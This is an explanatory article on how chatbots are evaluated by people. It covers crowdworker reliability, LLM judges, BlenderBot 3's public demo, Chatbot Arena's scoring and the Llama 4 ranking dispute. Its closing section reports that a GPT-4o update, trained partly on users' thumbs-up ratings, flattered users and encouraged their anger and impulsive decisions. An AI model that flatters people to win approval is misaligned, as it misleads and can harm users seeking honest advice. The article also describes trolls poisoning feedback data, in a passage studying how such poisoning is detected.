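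Xu and Malkin recorded when participants typed, pasted text or switched browser tabs. They suspected that more than 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants had used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with fewer than 10% on Prolific. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so the usual filter on approval rates had not kept the suspected workers out.

These are estimates, because the researchers couldn't confirm what anyone had done, and some people may only have used AI to correct their grammar. But the difference between the marketplaces is too large for this to explain easily. On Prolific, suspected use disappeared when the survey asked people not to use AI. On Mechanical Turk, the researchers blocked copy and paste, and the answers got worse.

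*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had used crowdworkers to collect written answers. Of those 100, 58 had used workers to evaluate what models wrote, and 44 had seen workers use language models. The most common signs of this were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work. Among the 44, 57% had excluded the suspect answers, while 14% had kept them without special treatment.

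Both studies concern written answers, so they don't show how many workers would let a model choose between two chatbots. But a worker in a chatbot test also has to write half of the conversation. If a language model writes that half, the conversation is close to one between two bots, and the judges have no way of knowing. ACUTE-Eval's check required judges to recognise a human speaker beside a weak chatbot. It would not help much, since a modern language model could probably pass it.

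Mechanical Turk's closure removed the marketplace with the worst figures, but researchers elsewhere still need to look for pasted text and fast answers.

### Methods designed to reveal particular faults

Several other groups tried to improve on simply asking judges which chatbot they preferred. Different groups checked whether any reply was acceptable, when a chatbot became recognizable as a bot, whether the judge was paying attention, or which specific errors the chatbot had made.

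A forced choice can't show whether the winning reply was any good, so Liu, Lange and colleagues also let workers select every suitable reply, or none. In one version, a worwho rejected every reply wrote a better one and continued the chat from there. Letting workers select any number of replies makes it possible to tell two good chatbots from two bad ones, but the researchers estimated that they needed 667 turns to detect a difference of ten percentage points between two chatbots with 80% power, compared with 196 for a forced choice. They warn that forced choices can exaggerate the difference between two similar chatbots.

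Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, let judges choose among the replies of several chatbots at once. As in FAIR's per-turn method, the chosen reply became part of a history that all the chatbots shared. They tested five English chatbots, including two sizes of BlenderBot. The correlation with detailed human ratings was 0.98 for their method, 0.84 when judges compared single replies without a continuing chat, and 0.55 when judges held separate chats with two bots side by side. With only five chatbots, one unusual result could change these figures a lot, but they support the idea that people judge replies well while they are in the conversation.

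*Spot The Bot* (2020) evaluates chatbots by how human they seem. Two chatbots talk to each other, and workers who read the chat label each speaker as human, bot or unsure. Some of the chats are between two people, so workers can't assume that every speaker is a bot. Different workers see the first two, three or five exchanges. If a worker identifies a bot after reading three exchanges, the bot became recognizable somewhere in those three. Otherwise, it "survived" at least that long. The method borrows survival analysis from medicine, where it is used to measure how long patients live after different treatments.

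This gives information that a single vote does not, such as how quickly people recognise a chatbot and which weaknesses reveal it. Replies that made no sense often revealed a chatbot, but vague replies mostly didn't. BlenderBot came first in both of the tests that included it.

Like self-chat, the method takes little human time, with each judgement taking about 25 seconds. The published estimate of 16 minutes of work per pair assumes 40 judgements, but the same paper's experiment collected six judgements for each of 45 chats.

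This method also has the same problem as self-chat. The Hugging Face chatbot, which people at ConvAI2 had rated above the organisers' baseline, lost 77% of its contests with that baseline when no human took part. Like FAIR's humanness question, the method rewards chatbots for falsely claiming to live a human life.

Ji and colleagues focused on screening out unreliable judges. Each worker had six chats on topics of their own choice and rated seven qualities on a scale from 0 to 100. One of the six chatbots was deliberately bad and sent random replies with some words swapped. The researchers kept a worker's results only if the worker rated this chatbot significantly lower than the others. Only 56% to 70% of workers passed.

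The researchers then adjusted every rating for the worker's habits:

adjusted rating = (rating − worker's average) / worker's standard deviation.

This corrects for workers who are generous or harsh. It also corrects for workers who use only the middle of the scale, which the calibration used at ConvAI2 could not do. When Ji and colleagues repeated the experiment, the ten chatbots' overall scores correlated at 0.97 with those from the first run. The chatbots varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

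The exception was how obviously the partner seemed to be a chatbot, which had a correlation of only 0.65. FAIR's humanness question covers something similar, so this may be one of the harder qualities to measure consistently.

The most detailed alternative was ABC-Eval, by Finch and colleagues. A judge reads a finished conversation and answers yes-or-no questions about every chatbot reply, such as whether it contradicts something the chatbot said earlier, gets a fact wrong or ignores the user. Judges first practised on three conversations with known answers, which is possible because people agree on contradictions much more easily than on preferences.

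They applied the method to 400 conversations between students and four chatbots, including BlenderBot 2. Each conversation had about 30 messages.

| Fault | Share of chatbot replies |
|---|---|
| Mistake about common knowledge | 15–20% |
| Irrelevant content | 10–20% |
| Lack of empathy or misread emotion | 5–15% |
| Ignoring the user | About 10% |
| Contradicting itself or the user, or repeating information | About 5% |

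The chatbots almost never wrote anything offensive, but the students, like the workers in FAIR's friendly chats, were cooperative.

Finch and colleagues also tested how many differences each method could detect among the six possible pairs of chatbots, using the same number of conversations for each method. Labels for false facts revealed significant differences in all six pairs, and labels for self-contradiction in five. Ratings of engagingness for a whole conversation revealed significant differences in two pairs, and side-by-side comparisons of engagingness in only one.

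The difference between the two methods is smaller per hour of work. Labelling one conversation took 15 minutes, while comparing two took just over four, so workers could make about three and a half comparisons in the time needed to label one conversation. But more comparisons would still not show which faults a chatbot had.

False facts were also a poor predictor of the students' ratings of a conversation, while mistakes about common knowledge, such as misunderstanding how everyday things work, were one of the best. The students seem to have marked a chatbot down for errors they could recognise but not for those they would have had to look up. A laboratory that relies on preference questions could therefore make a chatbot less truthful without seeing its score change.

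### Language models as judges

Marking every reply for a list of faults is slow work for people, so it's an obvious task for a language model. Most studies have instead tested whether models give the same ratings as people.

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Zhang, D'Haro and colleagues, 2023) tested 30 models on 12 sets of rated dialogues. For whole conversations, the correlation between ChatGPT's ratings and the reference ratings was 0.72 for coherence but 0.52 for diversity. However, GPT-4 had supplied the reference ratings for five of the six sets of whole conversations, so these figures largely measure agreement between two language models' ratings.

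Agreement with people is also an incomplete test. In *Measuring the Robustness of Reference-Free Dialogue Evaluation Systems*, Vasselli, Nohejl and Watanabe (2025) spoiled good replies or replaced them with bad ones, for example by scrambling the words, repeating the other speaker's last message, or putting a label such as "teacher:" in front. They then counted how often a judge scored the bad reply higher than the good one.

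Of the models the researchers tried, GPT-4o agreed with people best, but it still preferred the bad reply 10% of the time on casual conversations. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, reduced this to 3%. It also slightly reduced the model's agreement with people.

Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4o and would probably make fewer such mistakes. But a judge that perfectly reproduced people's preferences would also reproduce their blind spots, including accepting false facts they can't recognise. To find out whether a model can detect faults that people's preferences don't reflect, researchers need conversations with the faults already marked. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) uses Finch and colleagues' labels to test whether a model can detect nine kinds of behaviour in 1,634 chatbot replies.

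## BlenderBot 3: crowdworker tests followed by public release

Nearly all the judges in these comparisons were paid. In August 2022, Meta tested a new chatbot, BlenderBot 3, on crowdworkers and then opened it to any adult in the United States. The release showed how people reacted to the chatbot when they used it by choice rather than for pay.

### The paid tests

In *BlenderBot 3*, Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared the new chatbot with its two predecessors and with SeeKeR, an earlier Meta model that, like BlenderBot 3, can search the internet. The largest version of BlenderBot 3 has 175 billion parameters, about 65 times as many as the BlenderBot that did best against Meena in 2020.

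Workers had 100 conversations with each chatbot, playing a role that gave them something to talk about. Each conversation had 15 messages, eight of them from the chatbot. Workers marked whether each reply was consistent, knowledgeable, factually correct and engaging, then gave a final rating.

| Chatbot | Consistent | Knowledgeable | Factually incorrect | Engaging | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
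| BlenderBot (2020) | 87.0% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 93.9% | 4.32 |
| BlenderBot 2 | 83.0% | 22.9% | 3.1% | 92.5% | 4.11 |
| SeeKeR | 77.5% | 41.0% | 3.8% | 84.0% | 4.34 |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion | 80.6% | 46.3% | 3.3% | 89.0% | 4.27 |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion | 85.8% | 46.4% | 2.1% | 88.1% | 4.45 |

The largest BlenderBot 3 had the highest final rating, but BlenderBot 2 was the only older chatbot it beat by a statistically significant margin. The original 2020 BlenderBot had the largest share of engaging replies, although workers found few of them knowledgeable.

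Unlike FAIR's questions on engagingness and humanness, this test let workers mark false statements, though they still had to recognise them. The rate of factual errors fell from 3.1% for BlenderBot 2 to 2.1% for BlenderBot 3, a reduction of about a third. Meta AI's launch announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), reports a 47% reduction. Meta seems to have reversed the comparison, since BlenderBot 2 made roughly 47% more errors than BlenderBot 3. With about 800 replies per chatbot, the difference came to some eight replies and was not significant.

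In a second test, workers chose one of two tasks, drawn from a list of about 1,000, and asked the chatbot for help with it. They judged 64.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, compared with 33.2% for BlenderBot 2 and only 24.8% for the original BlenderBot, which had given the most engaging replies in the first test. The original's low score fits Doğruöz and Skantze's finding that it struggled to stick to a purpose.

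The researchers also asked BlenderBot 3 and OpenAI's InstructGPT about recent news, and expert evaluators checked the answers online. When ties are excluded, BlenderBot 3's answer was more up to date in 82% of comparisons but more truthful in only 51%. InstructGPT more often said it had heard nothing about the subject, which kept it from saying anything false. These comparisons don't measure how often either chatbot was wrong.

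### Safety tests without the filters

None of these questions covered offensive language. Shuster, Xu and colleagues tested for it automatically, on the model without its filters, using a classifier, a word list and a toxicity scorer. In safe conversations, at least one tool flagged 1.1% of BlenderBot 3's replies, compared with 2.8% for the original BlenderBot. The new model did worse than the original in the adversarial test, where the figures were 27.8% and 16.1%, and on a set of hateful statements, where the classifier flagged 42.6% of its replies and 6.5% of the original's.

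For the public version, Meta added a keyword list and a safety classifier that changed the subject, much like the filter it had tested on the original BlenderBot. Shuster, Xu and colleagues also describe special checks for topics such as self-harm and medical questions, but mention none for elections.

### Volunteers in a fantasy game

Meta's researchers already had evidence that people who chat for fun could be useful. In *Deploying Lifelong Open-Domain Dialogue Learning*, Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment in LIGHT, a fantasy text adventure whose first conversations came from crowdworkers. In each round, a player and a chatbot each played a character and wrote six messages. A program awarded the player stars for good acting and added the stars to a leaderboard.

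More than 13,000 people played the game, compared with 1,052 workers who wrote the paid dataset. Players received no money, so the researchers counted only the cost of advertising it. On that basis, a player's message cost about a fifth as much as a worker's.

The players' messages were also better training data for talking to players. The researchers trained models to pick the real next message in players' conversations from 20 options. Training on the full paid dataset gave 80.6% accuracy, and training on the same number of examples from players gave 83.6%. Reaching 80.6% with paid data cost more than eight times as much as with players' data.

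This test favoured the players' data because it used other players' conversations. The cost comparison also leaves out the work of building a game that people want to play. But the two groups talked differently. Players used "stab" more than eight times as often as workers and "hug" almost four times as often, while workers said more about farms and harvests.

The researchers measured engagement by the continue rate, the share of rounds after which a player went on to another. It ranged from 68% to 75%. Adding players' conversations to the training data raised the rate by 1.3 percentage points, but using a larger model lowered it by 3.2.

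Paid workers gave a small and a large model almost the same overall score, 3.67 and 3.69. They noticed fewer mistakes in the larger model but marked 5.3% of its messages as repetitive or boring, compared with 2.1% for the smaller one. A likely reason workers and players judged the models differently is that workers have to finish a dull conversation to get paid, while players can leave.

The continue rate doesn't measure truth or safety, and it depends on the game as well as the chatbot. When the researchers gave players more choices at the end of a round, the rate rose by 3.3 points even though the model was the same.

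### The public demo

BlenderBot 3 went online on August 5, 2022. Users had to accept that it might make untrue or offensive statements, and agree not to provoke offensive ones on purpose. They could give each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs down: off topic or ignoring them, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The chatbot then apologised and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

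By August 8, Meta had collected 70,000 conversations. Joelle Pineau, who led its fundamental AI research, published the first figures that day. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) later analysed conversations that users had agreed to share up to mid-November and paid crowdworkers to judge a sample of the messages, with three workers voting on each.

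| Who judged the 175-billion-parameter chatbot or its public versions | Chatbot messages | Inappropriate | Nonsensical | Off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users in a small trial before the launch | 9,197 | 0.16% | 1.10% | 1.15% |
| Users in the first days | 260,000 | 0.11% | 1.36% | 1% |
| Users, August to November | 2.76 million | 0.10% | 1.04% | 0.85% |
| Paid workers, sample from August to November | about 6,200 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 2.1% |

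The workers put another 6.4% of replies in a separate category for those that ignored the last message. Overall, they judged 83% of the chatbot's messages good, compared with 66% of the messages people wrote to it.

### What reporters found

The news coverage gave a very different impression. Gruber (2022) quotes an exchange in which a Business Insider reporter asked the chatbot who the current president was, and it named Donald Trump. When the reporter asked about Joe Biden, it answered that he had run in 2020 and lost.

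Faulty search may have caused this. The chatbot's first answer described Trump's election in 2016 and could have come from an old web page. Shuster, Xu and colleagues had warned that BlenderBot 3 sometimes copied outdated information from search results.

Bloomberg News' *Meta's AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) also reported that the chatbot falsely claimed Trump had won in 2020. Hearing's *Fortune* article *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022) described screenshots from Jeff Horwitz of the *Wall Street Journal*. In one, the chatbot called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich". In others, it gave conflicting opinions of Trump.

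The chatbot was also inconsistent about Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’*, Meyer (2022) collected answers that ranged from "a good businessman" to "too creepy and manipulative".

### Why few flags did not mean few failures

The first reason is that 0.11% of 260,000 messages is about 286, and a reporter needs only a few for a story. The percentage also gives a mildly rude reply the same weight as an antisemitic conspiracy theory. A false claim about an election might not count towards it, because the feedback menu put incorrect replies in the same category as nonsensical ones.

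Users also left most bad replies unflagged. The paid workers judged 1.1% of the sampled messages inappropriate, about eleven times the share that users flagged. If the sample was representative, the chatbot sent roughly 30,000 such messages between August and November. Conversations averaged about 12 chatbot messages, so if the inappropriate ones had been spread at random, about one conversation in eight would have contained at least one. The actual proportion of conversations was probably lower, because these messages were more common in hostile conversations.

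In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) help explain the missing flags. They watched 40 people use the BlenderBot 3 interface and interviewed them afterwards. To give feedback, participants had to break off the conversation and think about something else. One participant said, "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it." Paid workers didn't have this problem because judging the messages was their whole task.

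People who provoke a chatbot may have even less reason to report what it says. Xu and colleagues (2023) classed a conversation as adversarial if the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. By this rough measure, about a quarter of the conversations were adversarial. Workers found inappropriate replies about four times as often in adversarial conversations as in the others (2.4% against 0.59%), but users flagged them at almost the same rate in both groups (0.104% against 0.099%).

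The workers' judgements are also an imperfect standard. They rated 46% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate as good. Some users may have flagged harmless replies as a joke, but people also disagree about what is offensive, and a worker who reads only one exchange may miss what bothered the user.

After the launch and the press coverage, many conversations also turned to divisive politics or Meta. The small group of users Meta had attracted with advertisements before the launch talked much less about those subjects and triggered the safety classifier less often. The paid testers had assigned roles or tasks, so they had little reason to bring up a disputed election.

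The safety classifier also performed worse on the public conversations. Its F1 score for unsafe messages was 51, compared with 80 to 94 on three datasets written by crowdworkers. The comparison is somewhat biased against the classifier, because any unsafe replies in the public data were ones it had already missed.

News reports can't show how common the failures were. According to The Conversation's *Meta’s AI chatbot hates Mark Zuckerberg*, journalists immediately began asking the chatbot about Facebook. People also had more reason to share a shocking answer than a dull one, and a screenshot doesn't show how many attempts came before it. But the question about the president was an ordinary one, so even a single wrong answer shows that the chatbot could fail without provocation.

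### Meta's reply

Meta kept the demo running. Pineau wrote that it was "painful to see some of these offensive responses", but argued that public demos were important for building robust chatbots. She pointed to the warnings and the terms of use, and said Meta would use the conversations to improve BlenderBot 3. Meta AI had said in the launch announcement that long-term safety mattered even if it made a chatbot less engaging in the short term.

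Meyer thought the defence was fair, since Meta was running an experiment and not selling a finished product. He contrasted Meta's response with Microsoft's quick withdrawal of Tay in 2016. His main worry was that feedback from Americans alone could bias later versions towards American views.

The change in subjects after the launch supports Pineau's view that paid conversations are a poor guide to public use. But Meta could have found some faults without the 70,000 public conversations, for example by having its own staff ask the chatbot who was president.

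### Telling helpers from trolls

Training on public feedback is risky because people can give false feedback on purpose. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022), Ju, Xu and colleagues tried to separate "helpers", who give honest feedback, from "trolls", who don't.

The researchers began with a simulation based on messages that crowdworkers had already labelled safe or unsafe. They divided 200 messages among simulated users, about ten each, and trained a classifier on the users' labels. When every user was a helper, the classifier mislabelled 4% of the messages in a separate test set. When half the users were trolls who reversed 80% of their labels, the error rate rose to 31%.

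One remedy was to remove individual labels. The researchers trained a model on part of the data, used it to predict the labels in the rest, and removed any label that didn't match the prediction. Another was to remove every label from users whose labels too often differed from the model's predictions.

| Method | Error rate with half trolls |
|---|---|
| No filtering | 31% |
| Remove suspicious labels | 19% |
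| Remove suspicious users | 23% |
| Remove suspicious users, then suspicious labels from the rest | 12% |
| Remove exactly the false labels | 8% |

The last row shows the best possible filtering, which the researchers could do only because they had created the false labels themselves. Removing whole users worked less well than checking individual labels because even trolls gave some correct ones. Combining the two methods worked best.

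They also tried a softer method, which scores each label by

score = α × f + (1 − α) × g,

where f is the probability that the model gives to the user's label, g is the average of f for the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose that a user marks a message as safe and the model thinks there is a 40% chance that this is right. With α at 0.5, the score is 0.65 if the user's other labels average 0.9, but only 0.30 if they average 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.5, the program keeps the first user's label and removes the second's. This method reduced the error to 15%.

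The filters failed against what Ju and colleagues call "gaslight trolls", who submit only unsafe messages, word them so that they are hard to recognise, and mark them all as safe, behaviour that Ju and colleagues consider realistic. The combined method raised the error from 21% without filtering to 28%, and removing whole users raised it to 38%.

They then tested the softer method on 527 messages that people had written to BlenderBot 3. It was better at detecting poor messages than a method that judged each message alone, because people who wrote one bad message often wrote others. This supports looking at a user's whole record, but the test covered only the messages, not whether users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were honest.

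Filtering by agreement could also remove honest users. A user who objects to a slur that the model doesn't recognise looks just like a troll who marks safe messages as unsafe. Ju and colleagues did not test for this.

### What the feedback changed

Meta used the public conversations to train BlenderBot 3x, which Xu and colleagues presented in June 2023. The researchers labelled the chatbot's past replies as good or bad using a model trained mainly on crowdworkers' judgements, users' feedback and older safety datasets. They then trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. Following Ju and colleagues' work, they discarded the good examples from users who had written unsafe messages.

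| | BlenderBot 3 | BlenderBot 3x |
|---|---|---|
| Paid workers: good replies | 85.3% | 94.4% |
| Paid workers: inappropriate replies | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Paid workers: nonsensical replies | 4.6% | 2.5% |
| Users: thumbs up | 2.12% | 3.47% |
| Users: thumbs down | 1.63% | 1.40% |
| Users: nonsensical replies | 0.38% | 0.52% |

The workers judged replies in 213 conversations that had been safe up to that point, so their results don't show how the new version handled hostile people. The users' figures come from 957 conversations on the public site, where both versions used an improved safety classifier.

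Crowdworkers and users both preferred BlenderBot 3x, but by different amounts. The share of replies that workers judged bad fell by more than 60%, while the share that users gave a thumbs down fell by about 14%. Workers found fewer nonsensical replies, while users flagged slightly more, but there were so few flags that this increase could easily be due to chance.

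## Preference votes and user ratings in 2025: Llama 4 and GPT-4o

Meta trained BlenderBot 3x partly on feedback from people who used a research demo. By 2025, AI companies were collecting far more of this kind of feedback from their own customers and from Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. That April, two companies had problems with chatbots that people had rated highly. Meta reached second place on Chatbot Arena with an unreleased version of its Llama 4 Maverick model. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users.

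### How Arena turns votes into scores

Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a research project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and, in 2026, Arena. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models labelled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, the site also chooses which two models appear, so visitors can't vote by reputation.

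Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to face strong opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, instead use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each chatbot m a strength ξₘ. The probability that m beats another chatbot, k, is

P(m beats k) = 1 / (1 + exp(ξₖ − ξₘ)).

A program finds the chatbot strengths that best fit all the votes together. Two chatbots that were never paired in a vote can then be compared, as long as they have opponents in common.

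Arena publishes the strengths on a scale like the Elo ratings used in chess. On the standard Elo scale, a chatbot that leads by d points has a probability of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

In the first week of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 was first with 1507 points and Qwen3.8 Max was 22nd with 1480, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). For this 27-point gap, the formula gives the leader a 53.9% chance of winning a vote, so Qwen3.8 Max would be expected to win about 46 of every 100 votes between the two, leaving out ties. A 100-point lead corresponds to a 64% chance.

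Arena compares chatbots in pairs, as ACUTE-Eval did, but otherwise the two methods have little in common.

| | ACUTE-Eval | Arena |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Paid crowdworkers | Unpaid visitors |
| What they read | Two finished chats that other people had | Two answers to their own prompt |
| Subject | Mostly small talk | Anything the visitor wants to ask |
| Possible votes | One speaker or the other | A, B, tie or both bad |
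| What decides the vote | A set question, such as whom they would prefer for a long conversation | Whatever the visitor thinks makes an answer better |

An Arena visitor cares about the answer and knows what they meant by the question. But the 243,329 conversations that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 averaged only 1.3 turns, so most votes were about a single answer and couldn't reflect faults that appear only in a long chat. Chiang and colleagues also expected most visitors to be hobbyists and researchers, who may want different things from other users.

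Chiang and colleagues cite neither ParlAI nor ACUTE-Eval, and the ranking model they use dates from 1952, so the resemblance to ACUTE-Eval doesn't show that Arena grew out of FAIR's work.

To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers, using a search engine to verify facts. Visitors agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Visitors preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much weaker Llama 2 13B in 81% of cases, compared with 87% and 89% for the two experts. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to visitors making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. They also acknowledge that they studied helpfulness but not safety.

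### The Llama 4 that nobody could download

Anyone can download Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, but Meta entered a different version on Arena, called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". It came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. The downloadable version came 32nd when Arena tested it, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. That put it below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, most of which had been out for some time.

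Meta had partly disclosed the difference. Its announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", and its Llama website described this version as optimised for conversationality, as Tech Edition reports. But many people assumed the ranking applied to the model they could download.

Arena responded in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to Digital Watch, the experimental version consistently gave longer and more engaging answers than the downloadable version and, unlike it, often used emojis.

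Mark Zuckerberg later gave a similar explanation in a podcast interview that Willison quoted. He said the released version "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down".

The two results are good evidence that tuning a model for conversation can greatly change its rank. They are weaker evidence of how much more people liked the tuned version, because a small change in score can move a model many places when scores are close. They also don't show that the tuning made Maverick worse at anything. The problem was that a developer who chose Maverick for its rank would have got a different model from the one that was ranked.

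Arena said in April 2025 that it was changing its rules. The April 30, 2026 version of those rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, limits the leaderboard to models that are publicly available or will be within two weeks. If a model is not yet public, the company must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it has been tested again.

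### Length, formatting and cheerfulness

Arena's operators already knew that presentation affected votes. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran the site, measured the effect by adding features of style to the Bradley-Terry model. For length, the feature is

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which they then normalised. Dividing by the total means that a difference of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. The program estimates how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of winning, separately from the strength of the model that wrote it.

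| Feature | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 |
| Lists | 0.031 |
| Headings | 0.024 |
| Bold text | 0.019 |

If normalising means expressing each feature in standard deviations, as it usually does, a model whose answer is one standard deviation longer than an equally strong opponent's has a probability of winning of 1 / (1 + exp(−0.249)), or about 56%. That is equivalent to a lead of about 43 points, which was more than the gap between first place and 22nd in the September 2026 ranking.

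When LMSYS corrected for all four features, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The experimental Maverick fell from second to fifth under this kind of correction, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests*. Length and formatting therefore explain only part of its lead over the downloadable version.

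Tone may explain some of the rest. In a later analysis, Arena had a language model label the tone of each chatbot's answers, from "very negative" to "very positive". Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%. Neutral answers lost to every tone except "negative". Even very negative answers beat them 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke. When Arena corrected for tone and emojis as well as formatting, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose.

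A model that writes cheerfully may also be better in other ways. As with BlenderBot's minimum reply length, these studies also can't separate useful detail from padding. LMSYS gives the example of a worked solution to a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Correcting for length could therefore underrate the model. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could separate these effects.

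### Picking the best of many private versions

Meta had tried other versions besides the experimental Maverick. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied Arena records of two million contests and 243 models between January 2024 and April 2025. They report that Meta tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard shortly before releasing Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google tested 10 private versions between January and March 2025. A company could see all its scores and publish only the best.

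This can raise a score through luck alone. Every score is an estimate from a limited number of votes, so it is sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If a company tests N versions, then

E[max(s₁, s₂, …, s_N)] > E[sₖ],

where s₁ to s_N are the measured scores and E stands for the average over many repetitions. Suppose that 27 versions are equally good and that each score has a standard error of 10 points, or a 95% margin of about 20. The highest of the 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average.

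Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small image model, Aya Vision 8B. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They then entered two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, both of which had looked like good candidates for release. These scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the two copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was only noise. That is true, but a company that publishes its best score benefits from this noise. The dispute is over the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues put the gain in their simulation at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the figure depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen. Arena calculated a gain of about 11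 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, and said that it disappears as new votes come in.

Arena's argument is convincing when a version scored well by luck, because new votes won't favour that version. It doesn't apply when the versions differ in ways that affect votes. A company that tries 27 styles and keeps the one visitors like best will go on scoring well. Arena considers this a benefit of testing, and said in another statement, quoted by The Decoder, that helping models suit "millions of people's preferences" was "a positive thing". Users do gain if the preferred version explains things more clearly, but they may not if it only writes more and adds emojis.

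Singh and colleagues and Arena also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some companies knew they could run several at once. Arena said that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had helped Cohere, where several of the researchers work, with nine unreleased models in early 2025. The researchers acknowledge that they had an interest in the ranking, but that interest doesn't account for Meta's 27 versions.

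Arena adopted some of the changes that Singh and colleagues proposed. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of a model that was first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. It has not published a limit on private versions, such as three at a time, or banned companies from withdrawing results, the two proposals that would have done most to stop companies from choosing their best score. Arena's rules of April 2026 still let developers test several versions in private and withdraw them.

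### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's problem came from its own customers' ratings. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the chatbot much more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. The chatbot flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the chatbot's instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

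OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how an update made GPT-4o more sycophantic. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, among other things. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

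A simplified example shows how that can happen. Suppose that

reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval,

where w is the weight given to users' approval. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for approval, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

With the higher weight, training favours the flattering answer, although nothing about either answer has changed. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published its own.)

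Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good. The company also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used ChatGPT. These users seemed to like it.

But a few of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk with each new model before its release, said this one felt "slightly off". They didn't specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but none of its release tests measured it. Its safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, whereas a sycophantic chatbot can harm people who ask for advice in good faith.

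OpenAI had to weigh experts' vague doubts about the update against good results from users. It released the update, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

The user test was a poor check on the new training signal because both relied on thumbs-up ratings. If people give a thumbs up to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings will make the chatbot agree more, which will then look like an improvement in the test. FAIR had a similar problem when it tuned and tested BlenderBot with the same question, but its judges had only chosen between finished versions, whereas OpenAI used users' ratings in the training itself.

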